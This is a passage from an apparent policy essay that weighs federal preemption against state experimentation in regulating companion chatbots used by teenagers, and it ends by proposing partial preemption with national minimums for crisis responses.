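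A national regulator could also oversee chatbots better than the states. The Federal Trade Commission can build on its 2025 inquiry, while few state attorneys general have staff who could interpret technical evidence from chatbot companies. An agency with the power to demand the same data from every company would see problems that fifteen states, each with its own reporting form, might miss.

### The case for letting the states experiment

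Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a single courageous state may serve as a laboratory and try experiments without risk to the rest of the country. His argument is strongest when the right policy is unknown, and nobody yet knows how to make a companion chatbot safe for a 15-year-old. California is trying time limits, New York is banning kinds of conversation, and Connecticut is relying on industry standards. If Congress passed a national ceiling in 2027, it would be choosing among these approaches before any had produced results.

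Congress also struggles to correct its mistakes. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, passed in 1998, protects children only until they turn 13. Legislators have tried for years to extend it to teenagers, and the KIDS Act is another attempt. A federal ceiling written for the chatbots of 2027 could still be in force in 2050. States are quicker. California revised its chatbot law within a year, and New York added a second law within a year of its first taking effect.

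Preemption can also leave people with fewer legal protections. A bill that blocked state rules without setting federal ones would have left children with only lawsuits after they were harmed, and Blackburn abandoned the 2025 ban over a similar concern. When several attorneys general can enforce the law, enforcement can continue if one agency loses interest or its leaders change.

Brandeis's comparison of states to laboratories is a little generous to the states, though, because none has arranged to compare outcomes for its teenagers with those in other states. Most of the laws are partly copied from one another and take effect within months of each other, which makes them poor experiments, and the children who live under the worse rules are the ones harmed. The case for state variation would be much stronger if Congress or the states paid someone to measure its effects.

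Congress could displace the state laws only in part. It could set a national minimum for crisis responses and leave states free to go further. It could also make a few technical matters uniform, such as the format of the age signal from a phone, how long a company keeps age-check records, and what goes into a report on crisis referrals. Differences on those points protect nobody and make it harder for companies to comply and for researchers to compare states.
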